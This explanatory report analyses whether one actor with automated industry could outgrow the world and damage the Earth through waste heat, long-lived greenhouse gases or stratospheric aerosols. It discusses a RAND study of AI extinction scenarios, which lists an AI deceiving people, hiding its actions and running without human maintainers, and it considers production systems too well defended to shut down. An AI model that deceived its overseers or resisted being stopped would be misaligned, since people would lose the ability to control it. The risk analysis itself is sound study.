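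Energy gives a more cautious check. They allow the robots 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 500 times what humanity uses now, or nine doublings. If the growth rate doubles once for every three of these, the doubling time falls from a year to six or seven weeks just as the energy runs out. At one for every five, it only falls to about three and a half months. Doubling in days would require very fast learning or a wholly new kind of technology. (Machines small enough to spread like microbes would be a separate danger.)

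### Why most economists expect slow growth

These figures are far above what most economists expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ended in February 2026, included 69 economists. Their median forecast was US growth of about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots can do all the work in automated factories. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of about 3.5%.

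They had good reasons. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity after they became widespread. Power plants and factories take years to build. No developed economy has sustained growth of 10% a year, let alone 80%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the case with a model. They treat the tasks in an economy as weak links, so that output depends mostly on whichever tasks are in shortest supply. If AI did some tasks infinitely well, output would rise by a factor of

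(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy those tasks now make up, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. They take σ to be 0.3. All the work that people could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of the economy, so infinitely good AI in all of it would raise output by only 18%.

In Jones and Tonetti's fuller model, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. When machines across the whole economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, but only if no essential task is left to humans. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

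Binder replies that the workers AI replaces can do the tasks it can't. If one task in 20 still needs humans, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. The 18% figure leaves this out because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. Binder also measures physical output rather than its value, and an economy short of nurses and barristers can still double its steel production every year. This second reply matters most for a defector, because steel mills and power plants threaten the environment, and a reckless owner may not care about the rest of the economy.

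The weak-link argument is much stronger as a forecast of national income than as a limit on one actor's heavy industry. It still applies if robots can't do some task in mining or construction, because that one task would slow everything down.

Binder also wrote that predictions of slow growth implicitly predict that full automation won't happen. That isn't quite fair to the economists in the survey, who were asked to imagine almost exactly full automation. Slow growth in 2030 would also fit Binder's model, in which energy first doubles after about four years. But the economists' forecasts for 2050 in the same scenario do conflict with the model, because they ranged only from 1% to 7% growth a year, and even at 7% an economy takes ten years to double. Past data can't settle this disagreement, because no economy has ever run without workers.

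### A race between one actor and the rest

If fast growth is possible, the result depends on who chooses it. Suppose a reckless actor starts with a share s of the world's output and grows at rate g₁, while everyone else grows at g₂. It will match all the others combined after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (g₁ − g₂)

years. With 1% of the world's output at the start and growth of 0.8 a year against 0.4, that is ln 99 divided by 0.4, or about 11.5 years.

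A gap this large could arise just because the reckless actor reinvests all its output while the others consume half of theirs. In an example of Binder's, two countries start out equal except for this difference, and after two years the one that reinvests everything produces twice as much as the other. If the reckless actor burned fossil fuels while the others used solar power, the gap would be similar at first (0.79 against 0.45), but it would shrink as oil and gas became harder to extract.

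Environmental damage depends on the world's total industry, whereas the defector catching up with everyone else would matter in a war. The defector would match today's entire world output in less than six years, but would then have only about 9% of the total because the others would have grown tenfold. After 11.5 years, the world would be producing nearly 200 times as much as it does now, half of it in the supposedly careful economies. To limit the damage, those economies would have to pollute far less per unit of output or grow more slowly, and slower growth would let the defector catch up sooner.

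| Change to the example | Time until the defector draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5 years |
| The others stop growing | 5.7 years |
| The others grow at 0.6 | 23 years |
| The others match 0.8 after five years | Never (stays at 7% of the total) |
| An embargo cuts the defector's output to a third once | 14 years |
| An embargo lowers its growth to 0.5 | 46 years |
| An embargo lowers its growth to 0.4 or less | Never |
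| It runs out of land after growing a thousandfold | Never (peaks at 24% of the total) |

Others who saw the defector pulling ahead would probably invest more and copy its methods. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson thought copying would be very hard to prevent and might be the main thing that stops a leader from outgrowing everyone else. Davidson also expects growth to speed up as economies get larger. In that case, a trading bloc with more than half of the world's output would outgrow the rest, and an actor with 1% would keep falling further behind unless it had much better technology.

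The defector could also start earlier. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start quadruples output. But to make up for starting with 1%, the defector would need a lead of about six and a half years. Davidson considered a more extreme case in which a company with $1 trillion of physical capital has nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. Its capital would have to double every month. Davidson at first expected this not to happen but later found it more plausible, reasoning that AI would by then have improved itself far beyond human level.

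A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small nation could do so with a big enough head start, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third, and thinks a country with over half of the world economy could accept that. An embargo would be a serious obstacle for a country with 1%, which would have to learn to make almost everything it had been importing, including the machines that make advanced chips. As the table shows, a single loss of output would delay it by less than three years. A lasting fall in its growth rate could prevent it from outgrowing the rest of the world, so to stop it, an embargo would have to keep out goods that it can't learn to make.

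Finally, the defector needs room for its industry. In the original example, it has to grow almost 10,000-fold to catch up. If mines, factories and power plants covered 0.1% of its territory at the start, and it never used land more efficiently, it would fill the whole country after growing a thousandfold, which would take less than nine years. Its output would then be ten times today's world output, enough to worry everybody. To keep growing, it would have to use land better, take territory from others, or build at sea or in space. The heat from so much industry might stop its growth sooner.

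## Could one actor's industry overheat or exhaust the Earth?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The energy that moves a car becomes heat in its brakes, tyres and the air around it, and a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, so an industry that keeps doubling will eventually warm the whole planet, even if it emits no greenhouse gases.

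### The Earth's energy balance

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. The average over the whole globe, including the night side, is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts or so. It also emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it warms. If something adds heat, the surface warms until the Earth radiates the extra heat away too.

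Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the incoming sunlight, A the share that the Earth reflects, Q the waste heat per square metre and T the surface temperature in kelvins. σ is a physical constant, and τ measures how easily the surface's radiation escapes through the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases lower τ and industry raises Q, and both raise T. Such factors can be compared by their radiative forcing, which is the change each causes in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre.

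Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1×10¹⁴ square metres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam put the forcing from human greenhouse emissions at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

Waste heat is more noticeable where people burn a lot of fuel. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, 2009) estimated it at 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. In Flanner's climate model, these emissions did not warm any continent significantly, and neither did those expected for 2040, but one scenario for 2100 added 0.4 to 0.9 °C.

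### What a hundredfold rise would do

If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre. Much of the research on the effects comes from astronomers studying how much energy an alien civilisation could use before it ruined its planet. *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (Catling, Krissansen-Totton and Robinson, 2024) assumes that each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the Earth by about 0.75 °C, a typical figure in climate science. On that assumption, a hundredfold rise would cause about 3 °C of warming, and a 500-fold rise about 15 °C.

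Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, estimate much less warming. They find that warming the Earth by 7 °C would take 1.2×10¹⁶ watts, or 600 times present energy use, and warming it by 12 °C would take 2.2×10¹⁶ watts. Their estimate is lower mainly because they hold the Earth's reflectivity and greenhouse effect fixed. In reality, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Catling and colleagues' figure includes such feedbacks, so it is the better guide for a few degrees of warming, but beyond 10 °C it is a rough extrapolation.

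The disagreement hardly matters for a defector that grows fast enough. A defector that starts with 1% of the world's energy use would have to grow 10,000-fold to reach a hundred times the world's current use, which takes just over 13 doublings. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, close to Binder's estimate for automated industry, that is about 16 years.

| Eventual warming | Multiple of present world energy use, with feedbacks | Years for the defector to reach it | Multiple without feedbacks | Years |
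|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 100 | 16 | 260 | 18 |
| 7 °C (first small zones too hot to survive in) | 240 | 17 | 600 | 19 |
| 12 °C (most inhabited places too hot) | 410 | 18 | 1,100 | 20 |

The growth rate matters far more. It would take 29 years to reach 3 °C of warming if the defector's energy use doubled every 26 months, but less than seven if it doubled every six months. In Binder's model of today's economy, the first two doublings of energy are slow, which would add about four years.

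The table also leaves out the delay from the oceans, which warm slowly. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts the climate's effective heat capacity at about 4.8×10²³ joules per degree. By the time the defector reached the hundredfold level, it would have released about 1.1×10²³ joules in total, enough to warm the Earth by only about 0.2 °C. But if it kept growing, the full 3 °C and the full 12 °C would each arrive four or five years later than in the table.

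That delay is useful because waste heat, unlike carbon dioxide, doesn't build up in the air. If somebody shut the industry down in year 16, the forcing would end almost immediately. Waste heat would cause irreversible damage only if nobody could stop the machines, or if they ran long enough to destroy something that can't recover, such as an ice sheet or a species.

The defector would also overheat its own territory first. If it had 1% of the world's land and released 2×10¹⁵ watts there, each square metre would give off more than 1,300 watts, day and night, about as much as direct sunlight above the atmosphere. If none of the heat escaped sideways, the ground would have to reach about 190 °C to radiate it all away. But winds and seawater would carry most of it off, so the neighbours would suffer long before the other side of the world did. Machines can tolerate more heat than people, but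 a sensible defector would probably spread its industrial plants along coasts or out to sea.

### Coal, uranium and fusion

Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion all release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. So does geothermal power, though some of that heat would have escaped anyway. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) argues that heat from such sources would keep warming the Earth even after the world had controlled its carbon dioxide. Wind turbines and dams add little or no heat, because the energy of wind and falling water would have turned into heat anyway.

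A defector that relied on fuel would need an enormous amount of it. Growing to 2×10¹⁵ watts at this pace uses about 109,000 exajoules in total (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and the world now uses 633 a year). Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, list the energy in the world's remaining fuels:

| Fuel | Energy (exajoules) |
|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 |
| Oil | 33,400 |
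| Natural gas | 27,400 |
| Uranium | 5,600 |
| Deuterium in seawater (for fusion) | 15,800,000,000,000 |

All the world's oil, gas and uranium together would not be enough to reach the hundredfold level. This assumes today's reactors, and breeder reactors could get many times more energy from the same uranium. Coal would be enough if the defector had a large share of it. A defector with a fifth of the world's coal could just about reach the hundredfold level, but one with 1% would run out when it was using about five times as much energy as the whole world does now.

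A defector that burned coal would threaten the climate with carbon dioxide well before its waste heat mattered. Zhang and Caldeira (2015), in *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing*, calculated that the carbon dioxide from a burned fuel traps more heat within two months than the fire gave off. Over the gas's long life in the atmosphere, it traps more than 100,000 times as much heat as the fire gave off.

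Fusion is the energy source that could make waste heat the main danger. The deuterium in the oceans would last about 250 million years at the hundredfold level. The easiest fusion reaction also needs lithium, and Catling and colleagues estimate that known lithium ores would supply 10¹⁵ watts for about 60 years. The defector would need about 6% of that lithium to complete its 16 years of growth, and seawater contains far more.

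But nobody yet sells electricity from a fusion plant. For the 16-year scenario to work, the defector would need fusion or breeder reactors that its robots could build as quickly as everything else. It would need them early, because its other fuels would soon run short. This would be hard, though perhaps less so for an actor with very capable AI.

### Solar power runs out of land first

Solar panels mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they absorb light the ground would have reflected. For panels that turn all the light they absorb into useful power P, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

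Q = P(A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

where Aₛ is the share of light that the panels reflect. If they reflect nothing and the Earth reflects 30%, the extra heat is 30% of the power. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that such ideal collectors would have to cover about 40% of the planet to warm it by 12 °C, while supplying three times as much power as the fuels that would cause the same warming.

Real panels do worse, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge. For example, a panel might convert 20% of sunlight into electricity and reflect 5%. On sand that reflects 30%, it absorbs an extra 25% of the light, so the heat it adds slightly exceeds the electricity it supplies. On a forest that reflects 10%, it adds only a quarter as much heat as electricity. A solar-powered defector could therefore warm the planet quite a lot by covering bright deserts, but the area covered would have to be very large.

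About 200 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of land, averaged over day, night and weather. A panel that is 20% efficient turns this into 40 watts of electricity. Generating 2×10¹⁵ watts would require 5×10¹³ square metres of panels, enough to cover about a third of all land. Catling and colleagues point out that people already occupy or manage more than half of the land free of ice sheets.

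A defector with 1% of the world's land would get about 6×10¹³ watts by covering all of it with solar panels. That is three times what the world uses now, and the defector would reach it after about ten years. The direct effect on global temperature would still be around 0.1 °C. To grow further, the defector would have to take land from others, who would face an invasion long before dangerous heat.

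The defector could get around this by floating panels at sea. They could supply 2×10¹⁵ watts from about 14% of the ocean, much of which belongs to no country. The panels would have to survive storms and salt, and other countries would have to decide whether to let them stay. The defector could also collect sunlight in space and beam it down, but that energy would add to the Earth's heat just as fusion does, and Catling and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily beam down 10¹⁵ watts safely.

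### Long-range forecasts of overheating

Balbi and Lingam asked how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before it made its planet uninhabitable. They started from the world's energy use in 1800 and let it grow by 1, 2 or 3% a year. They considered two thresholds. The first is 6 °C of warming, which some ecological models suggest would make global biodiversity collapse. The second is about 42 °C of warming, at which so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans to space. They found that even 1% annual growth would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years.

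The paper leaves out climate feedbacks, so it probably underestimates the warming. It also makes the much bigger assumption that growth continues for centuries, and it describes a levelling-off as one way a civilisation might survive. For a fast-growing defector, the same equation gives about 19 years to reach the 6 °C threshold and less than four more to reach the 42 °C threshold.

Nachtrieb and Smith chose a far more extreme threshold: waste heat bringing the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin Limit. They calculated that this would take about 22,000 times present energy use. At 15% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in 67 years.

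That date is not a credible forecast, because Nachtrieb and Smith apply the recent 15% growth rate of AI's electricity use to all the energy the world uses. AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If they had started from AI's own electricity use, their date would be about 40 years later.

They also leave out the greenhouse effect, so their calculation starts at about −18 °C instead of the actual average of 15 °C. Starting at 15 °C would halve the energy needed and bring the date forward by about five years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100 °C. By Catling and colleagues' figure, 12 °C of warming needs only about 400 times present energy use, which would take 40 years at 15% growth.

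Nachtrieb and Smith are right that even vast energy supplies add little time when growth is exponential. If the Earth could tolerate twice as much waste heat, the defector would reach the limit after only one more doubling. The supposedly careful economies also grow exponentially. In the race described earlier, they reach nearly 100 times today's world output in less than 12 years. If they all ran on fusion and used as much energy per unit of output as now, they would cause about 3 °C of warming even without the defector.

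### Has the Earth already passed a heat limit?

In *Part II*, Zhu and Zhu claim that the Earth is already beyond the rate of heat dissipation needed for long-term ecological stability, and that heat from human activity will cross critical thresholds in less than 6.5 years.

Zhu and Zhu's countdown uses the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and what it sends back into space. The imbalance is a real concern, and Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* reports that its ten-year average reached a record in 2025. Zhu and Zhu use a value of 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19×10²² joules a year. They estimate that the Earth was 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming and that closing the gap would take 1.42×10²³ joules. Dividing that by the yearly imbalance gives 6.5 years.

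Waste heat is only about 0.04 watts per square metre, or 1/36 of the imbalance, so it is a mistake to call the whole imbalance waste heat. Nearly all the rest is sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping as infrared radiation, or that the Earth no longer reflects. If people stopped releasing heat but greenhouse gases stayed the same, the countdown would lengthen from 6.5 years to about 6.7. The electricity AI used in 2024 comes to only about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre.

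Zhu and Zhu made the same point a month later in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), where they attribute 35 parts in 36 of the imbalance to the atmosphere and conclude that ending all direct heat emissions would hardly change the trend. This largely undermines the earlier claim about waste heat. Passing 1.5 °C would also do serious harm, but it would be nowhere near enough to make the Earth uninhabitable in the sense used here.

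### Oxygen, water and farmland

Oxygen, drinking water and farmland all run out in Critch's Production Web story. Only the oxygen is shared by everyone, because winds mix it through the whole atmosphere. It is also by far the hardest of the three to use up.

The air contains about 1.2×10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen. Burning every living thing would use about 1.5×10¹⁵ kilograms, or roughly 0.1%. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's list would use about 4%. The air would then feel like air about 350 metres higher up, which most people wouldn't notice, but the carbon dioxide would be catastrophic. If all photosynthesis stopped, eight billion people would take hundreds of thousands of years to breathe the rest of the oxygen.

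Making metal wouldn't help the defector use up the atmosphere's oxygen either. Most iron ore already contains oxygen, so iron that rusts only takes back what smelting removed. Ordinary rock holds far more carbon than all the fossil fuels, but at very low concentrations. If the rock were half a per cent carbon, removing a quarter of the oxygen would mean digging up and roasting a layer more than 50 metres thick across all the world's land, and the digging would destroy the land before the oxygen fell that far.

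Industry can use up the water in a particular place but not the world's water, because what evaporates soon falls again as rain. If the defector got rid of 2×10¹⁵ watts of heat by evaporating fresh water, it would need about 26,000 cubic kilometres a year, well over half the flow of all the world's rivers. Countries downstream of it or above the same groundwater could lose their supply, while those on other continents would keep theirs. The defector could also cool its plants with seawater.

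People who lost their rivers could desalinate seawater if they had enough energy. Desalination takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing all the fresh water that humanity now takes from rivers, lakes and wells would require about 7% of the energy the world now uses. Pumping it far inland would take more energy. A rich automated economy could supply its cities and much of its farming this way, but it couldn't save the wild rivers and wetlands.

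Farmland is local too. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that today's 1.4 billion hectares of cropland could feed about 17 billion people who ate only plants and wasted nothing, so roughly half of it would be enough for everyone alive now if they shared the food. The real margin is smaller because people eat meat, waste food and can't always afford what others grow. Losing a major exporter's harvest could cause a famine far beyond its borders, even if most of the world's soil was still good.

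Cropland covers about a tenth of all land, so a defector with 1% of the land could not pave over enough cropland to starve the world. The solar panels needed for a hundredfold rise in energy use would cover more than three times the area of all cropland, but the defector would have to conquer most of that area first. Its quickest way to ruin fields it doesn't own is to change the climate, and if it has coal, it could do that sooner with carbon dioxide than with waste heat.

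## Could one actor change the whole atmosphere?

A defector can change everyone's air from its own territory, whereas it can pave over farmland only on land it controls. Winds carry a gas around its own band of latitude in a few weeks and through the rest of the hemisphere in another month or two. The gas takes about a year to cross the equator, because air from the two hemispheres mostly rises where it meets rather than mixing. Within about two years, the concentration is nearly the same everywhere.

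That concentration depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. As with ordinary pollution, the careful majority can offset a defector's emissions by cutting its own, but it can't cut more than it emits. If the majority releases very little of some gas, giving it up completely makes almost no difference, and the defector alone sets the level.

### How long a gas stays

Rain washes some substances out of the air within days. Plants and oceans absorb others, and chemical reactions or strong sunlight high in the atmosphere destroy most of the rest. Some synthetic gases resist all of this for centuries or longer. If a substance disappears at a steady rate, the share still in the air after t years is

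e^(−t/τ)

where τ is its average stay in years.

| Average stay | Share left after 10 years | Share left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.005% | practically none |
| 10 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 years | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Carbon dioxide doesn't fit this formula. Plants and oceans take up about half of any release within decades, but roughly a fifth stays in the air for thousands of years.

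The average stay also determines how much can build up. If a defector releases E tonnes every year, the amount in the air approaches E × τ. If the release is a million tonnes a year, a substance that stays for one year on average never exceeds a million tonnes, and it is almost gone a few years after the release stops. A gas that stays for 1,000 years on average reaches about 95 million tonnes after a century and keeps rising.

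The main test of irreversibility is whether a change to the air outlasts the activity that caused it. Waste heat stops almost as soon as the machines do, but a long-lived gas keeps warming the Earth after its maker has surrendered, gone bankrupt or died, unless somebody finds a way to remove it or cool the planet by other means.

### The RAND study

In May 2025, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon set out to test a hypothesis: that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed, and nothing short of the death of the whole species counted. Vermeer retold the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill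 Off Humans?*

They examined three scenarios. In the first, an AI fires all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. They concluded that some people would survive, because humanity is too spread out to target, the fires would make less ash than the meteor that ended the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The pandemic scenario was harder to dismiss, and the team could not rule out extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

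The last scenario was deliberate overheating. Ordinary climate change didn't qualify as an extinction threat, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can mass-produce much stronger greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them would heat the Earth until no refuge was left. The RAND report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

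According to the same report, it was unclear what AI would contribute. That uncertainty matters much less here than in a study of AI, because a human defector with enough chemical plants would be just as dangerous.

### How much gas would it take?

A few hundred megatons is less than the plastic the world makes in a year, but it is far more than the world makes of these gases. Factories now produce very roughly one or two million tonnes of synthetic greenhouse gases a year, mostly refrigerants, and about a million tonnes a year escapes into the air. At that rate, releasing 300 megatons would take about three centuries. Most of what escapes today breaks down within decades. Only a few per cent lasts for thousands of years, and releasing 300 megatons of those longer-lived gases at present rates would take about 10,000 years.

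Vermeer's figure also looks too low. The atmosphere weighs about 5.1×10¹⁵ tonnes, so 300 megatons of gas would make up about 60 parts per billion of it by weight. Judging by the known heat-trapping strength of synthetic gases, that would cause a radiative forcing of roughly 2 to 7 watts per square metre. At Catling and colleagues' 0.75 °C per watt per square metre, the Earth would eventually warm by about 1.5 to 5 °C. This would be a disaster, especially on top of past warming, but people could still live near the poles and in most temperate countries.

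On the same assumptions, 12 °C of warming, which would make most inhabited places too hot, would take 0.7 to 2.4 billion tonnes. Removing the last refuges would take more. Feedbacks on a very hot Earth could be much stronger than this calculation assumes, which would lower the total. Even so, a few hundred million tonnes seems more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

This correction adds little time if the defector's industry is growing exponentially. Suppose it starts by releasing 10,000 tonnes of the gas a year, 1% of what now escapes worldwide, and doubles its output every 14 months, as in Binder's estimate for automated industry. It would have released 300 megatons after about 16 or 17 years, and five times that amount within another three years. If it put most of its economy into the effort, it could start at a higher rate and finish sooner.

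A shortage of raw materials might limit the defector. The world extracts far less of the raw materials for these gases than of the oil and gas used to make plastic, so the comparison with plastic makes the task look easier than it is. A defector would have to expand the mines as well as the factories, or get supplies from countries that might ask what they were for.

### Four conditions for success

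The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and keeping its actions hidden
- the ability to keep working without human maintainers

If any one were missing, the attempt would fail.

These conditions are demanding today, but a highly automated economy would meet two of them for ordinary commercial reasons, because AI systems would already run the chemical plants and robots would already maintain them. If few people work at the plants, there are also fewer people to deceive. If the defector is a human owner, an obedient AI doesn't have to persuade anybody, because the owner gives the order. The remaining conditions are the objective and the ability to avoid being stopped.

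Vermeer's reason for the fourth condition is that an AI would have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed. This is a strong point about pandemics but a weaker one about gases that last for centuries, since the heat would reach the survivors without further effort. The machines would only have to keep running until they had released enough gas.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not need to hurry once people had lost control of it. This is right for long-lived gases, because a slow release does nearly as much damage as a fast one. But the objection assumes that people have lost control of AI everywhere. If only one actor has defected, a slow release gives the others more time to find it.

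### Could it happen by accident?

Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. According to The Sociable's summary of the RAND report, anyone heating the Earth on this scale would have to hide it from human observers, which they could do only if they knew they were doing it. This is convincing in today's economy, where no company would release 300 times the world's yearly emissions by mistake.

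Automated industry weakens the argument because a large enough economy could release that much as a by-product, without anyone intending harm. In the race described earlier, world output grows nearly 200-fold in 11.5 years. If leaks of synthetic greenhouse gases grew in step with output, they would total about 370 megatons by then, which is the amount Vermeer was worried about. The supposedly careful economies would be responsible for two-thirds of those leaks.

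If the mix of gases stayed the same, most of the 370 megatons would disappear within decades of the last leak. The longest-lived gases would make up only about 10 megatons, with a forcing of a few tenths of a watt per square metre at most. Waste heat from the same economies would be about 8 watts per square metre if they ran on fusion, so heat would normally become the bigger problem, unless an industry used a new process that emitted much more of a long-lived gas.

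Such an industry probably wouldn't leak a known gas for long without noticing, since the owner's AI could measure the leak and work out the consequences. A misled defector might miss a new by-product that nobody had studied. A careless one would notice and continue anyway, as the factories that illegally released the refrigerant CFC-11 in the 2010s presumably did, to save money.

The main gap in the RAND argument is carelessness. A careless defector doesn't want anyone to die, so it doesn't meet the first of the four conditions, and it needs to hide only if others can stop it. The factories in Critch's Production Web operate openly because they are too well defended to shut down. RAND's judgement is therefore sound if people stop every dangerous release they can see, but an actor too strong to stop could ruin the atmosphere without meaning to.

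### Particles that cool the Earth

One actor could also cool the Earth by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather, where they would reflect a little sunlight back to space. This is called stratospheric aerosol injection. The usual proposal is to release sulphur, as volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth in this way.

Like gases, the particles cross borders. Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* explains that they spread evenly around the globe at a given latitude and then drift towards the poles, so nobody can confine the effects to one region. They don't last as long as the worst gases, however. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) describes engineered particles designed to stay aloft for about a year, which requires aircraft to fly above 18.5 kilometres.

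Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered but did not recommend a programme that would cool the Earth by 1 °C by 2050. The Earth would cool by about half a degree per decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. The programme would need one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, carried by between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft, and no existing aircraft can do the job.

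Estimates of the cost vary a lot:

| Source | Cost per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier study, reported in Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* | $2 to 2.5 billion | The average over the first 15 years |
| Horton and colleagues | Tens of billions of dollars | A large-scale programme |
| *From Particles to Policy* (2026) | About $100 billion | Reflecting about 2.5 watts per square metre |

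Even the highest figure is less than a tenth of the yearly income of a country with 1% of the world's output. A single state could certainly afford it, and Horton and colleagues think the richest companies and individuals possibly could too.

Building the aircraft and overcoming other states' opposition would be harder than paying for the fleet. Horton and colleagues count only ten states whose aerospace industries could build the aircraft. Companies in those industries depend so heavily on government that they would be very unlikely to build such a fleet against their governments' wishes. The fleet also needs air bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, which six of the ten states can already use. Only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition, because either could stop any of the other eight. Horton and colleagues don't think anyone can know in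 advance whether the two could stop each other.

The limit of ten states might no longer hold with automation. If AI could design a high-altitude aircraft and robots could build it anywhere, many more countries could assemble a fleet. They would still have to keep hundreds of aircraft flying year after year while stronger countries objected. A smaller programme is easier because modified existing aircraft could reach the lower stratosphere over the poles, according to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*.

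### The free driver

Economists usually describe climate change as a free-rider problem, in which each country leaves the expensive work of cutting emissions to the others. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, pointed out that cooling the planet with particles creates the opposite problem. This kind of cooling is so cheap that a single state that felt threatened could do it alone.

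For example, suppose three countries want the Earth to be cooler by 0.2, 0.5 and 2 °C. Each can add particles, but none can take them out again. Once the air is 0.5 °C cooler, the first two countries have no reason to add any more. The third still wants another 1.5 °C and supplies it. If θᵢ is the amount of cooling that country i wants and cost is no obstacle, everybody gets

X = max(θᵢ)

Weitzman called the third country a free driver, because it sets the temperature for all the others.

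This has the same form as a best-shot good, except that a higher city wall is good for everybody inside, whereas more cooling than a country wants harms it. More actors make the problem worse, as with weakest-link goods. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021) cites early game theory research which found that uncoordinated actors might overcool the Earth. Weitzman proposed that countries decide by vote, using a rule that weighs the harm from too much cooling against the harm from too little.

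The model's weak point is that it leaves out retaliation. A country that cooled everyone else's climate without permission could face sanctions or an attack on its air bases. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* argues that even powerful countries would face constraints that reduce their incentive to act alone. Horton and colleagues reach similar conclusions, and the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) finds that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. Still, none of this would do much to deter a superpower or an actor that didn't care about the consequences.

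A free driver who suddenly cooled the Earth by several degrees could ruin harvests in many countries at once. The world's grain stocks would last only some months, so many people could starve before the particles fell out of the air. But the defector would have to keep replacing the particles to sustain the cooling, and if somebody grounded its fleet, the sunlight would return within a year or two. Particles could therefore cause mass death, but they are a poor way to make the Earth permanently uninhabitable. A badly chosen particle could also damage the ozone layer, and *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* notes that nobody is sure how fully nature would recover from such extreme cases.

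### Who is working on it?

No country has begun cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and as of December the world still hadn't decided whether to use the technology (Kushnir, 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*). But interest has grown quickly. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). In November, researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland (Heatmap News, 2026, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*).

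Washington and Beijing have begun to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security, according to *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want these technologies for a strategic advantage. China already has a very large national project, Sky River, to increase rainfall over its territory. The project has raised concerns about shared water in the atmosphere, according to a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Most experts don't count rainmaking as geoengineering, since its effects are local and brief.

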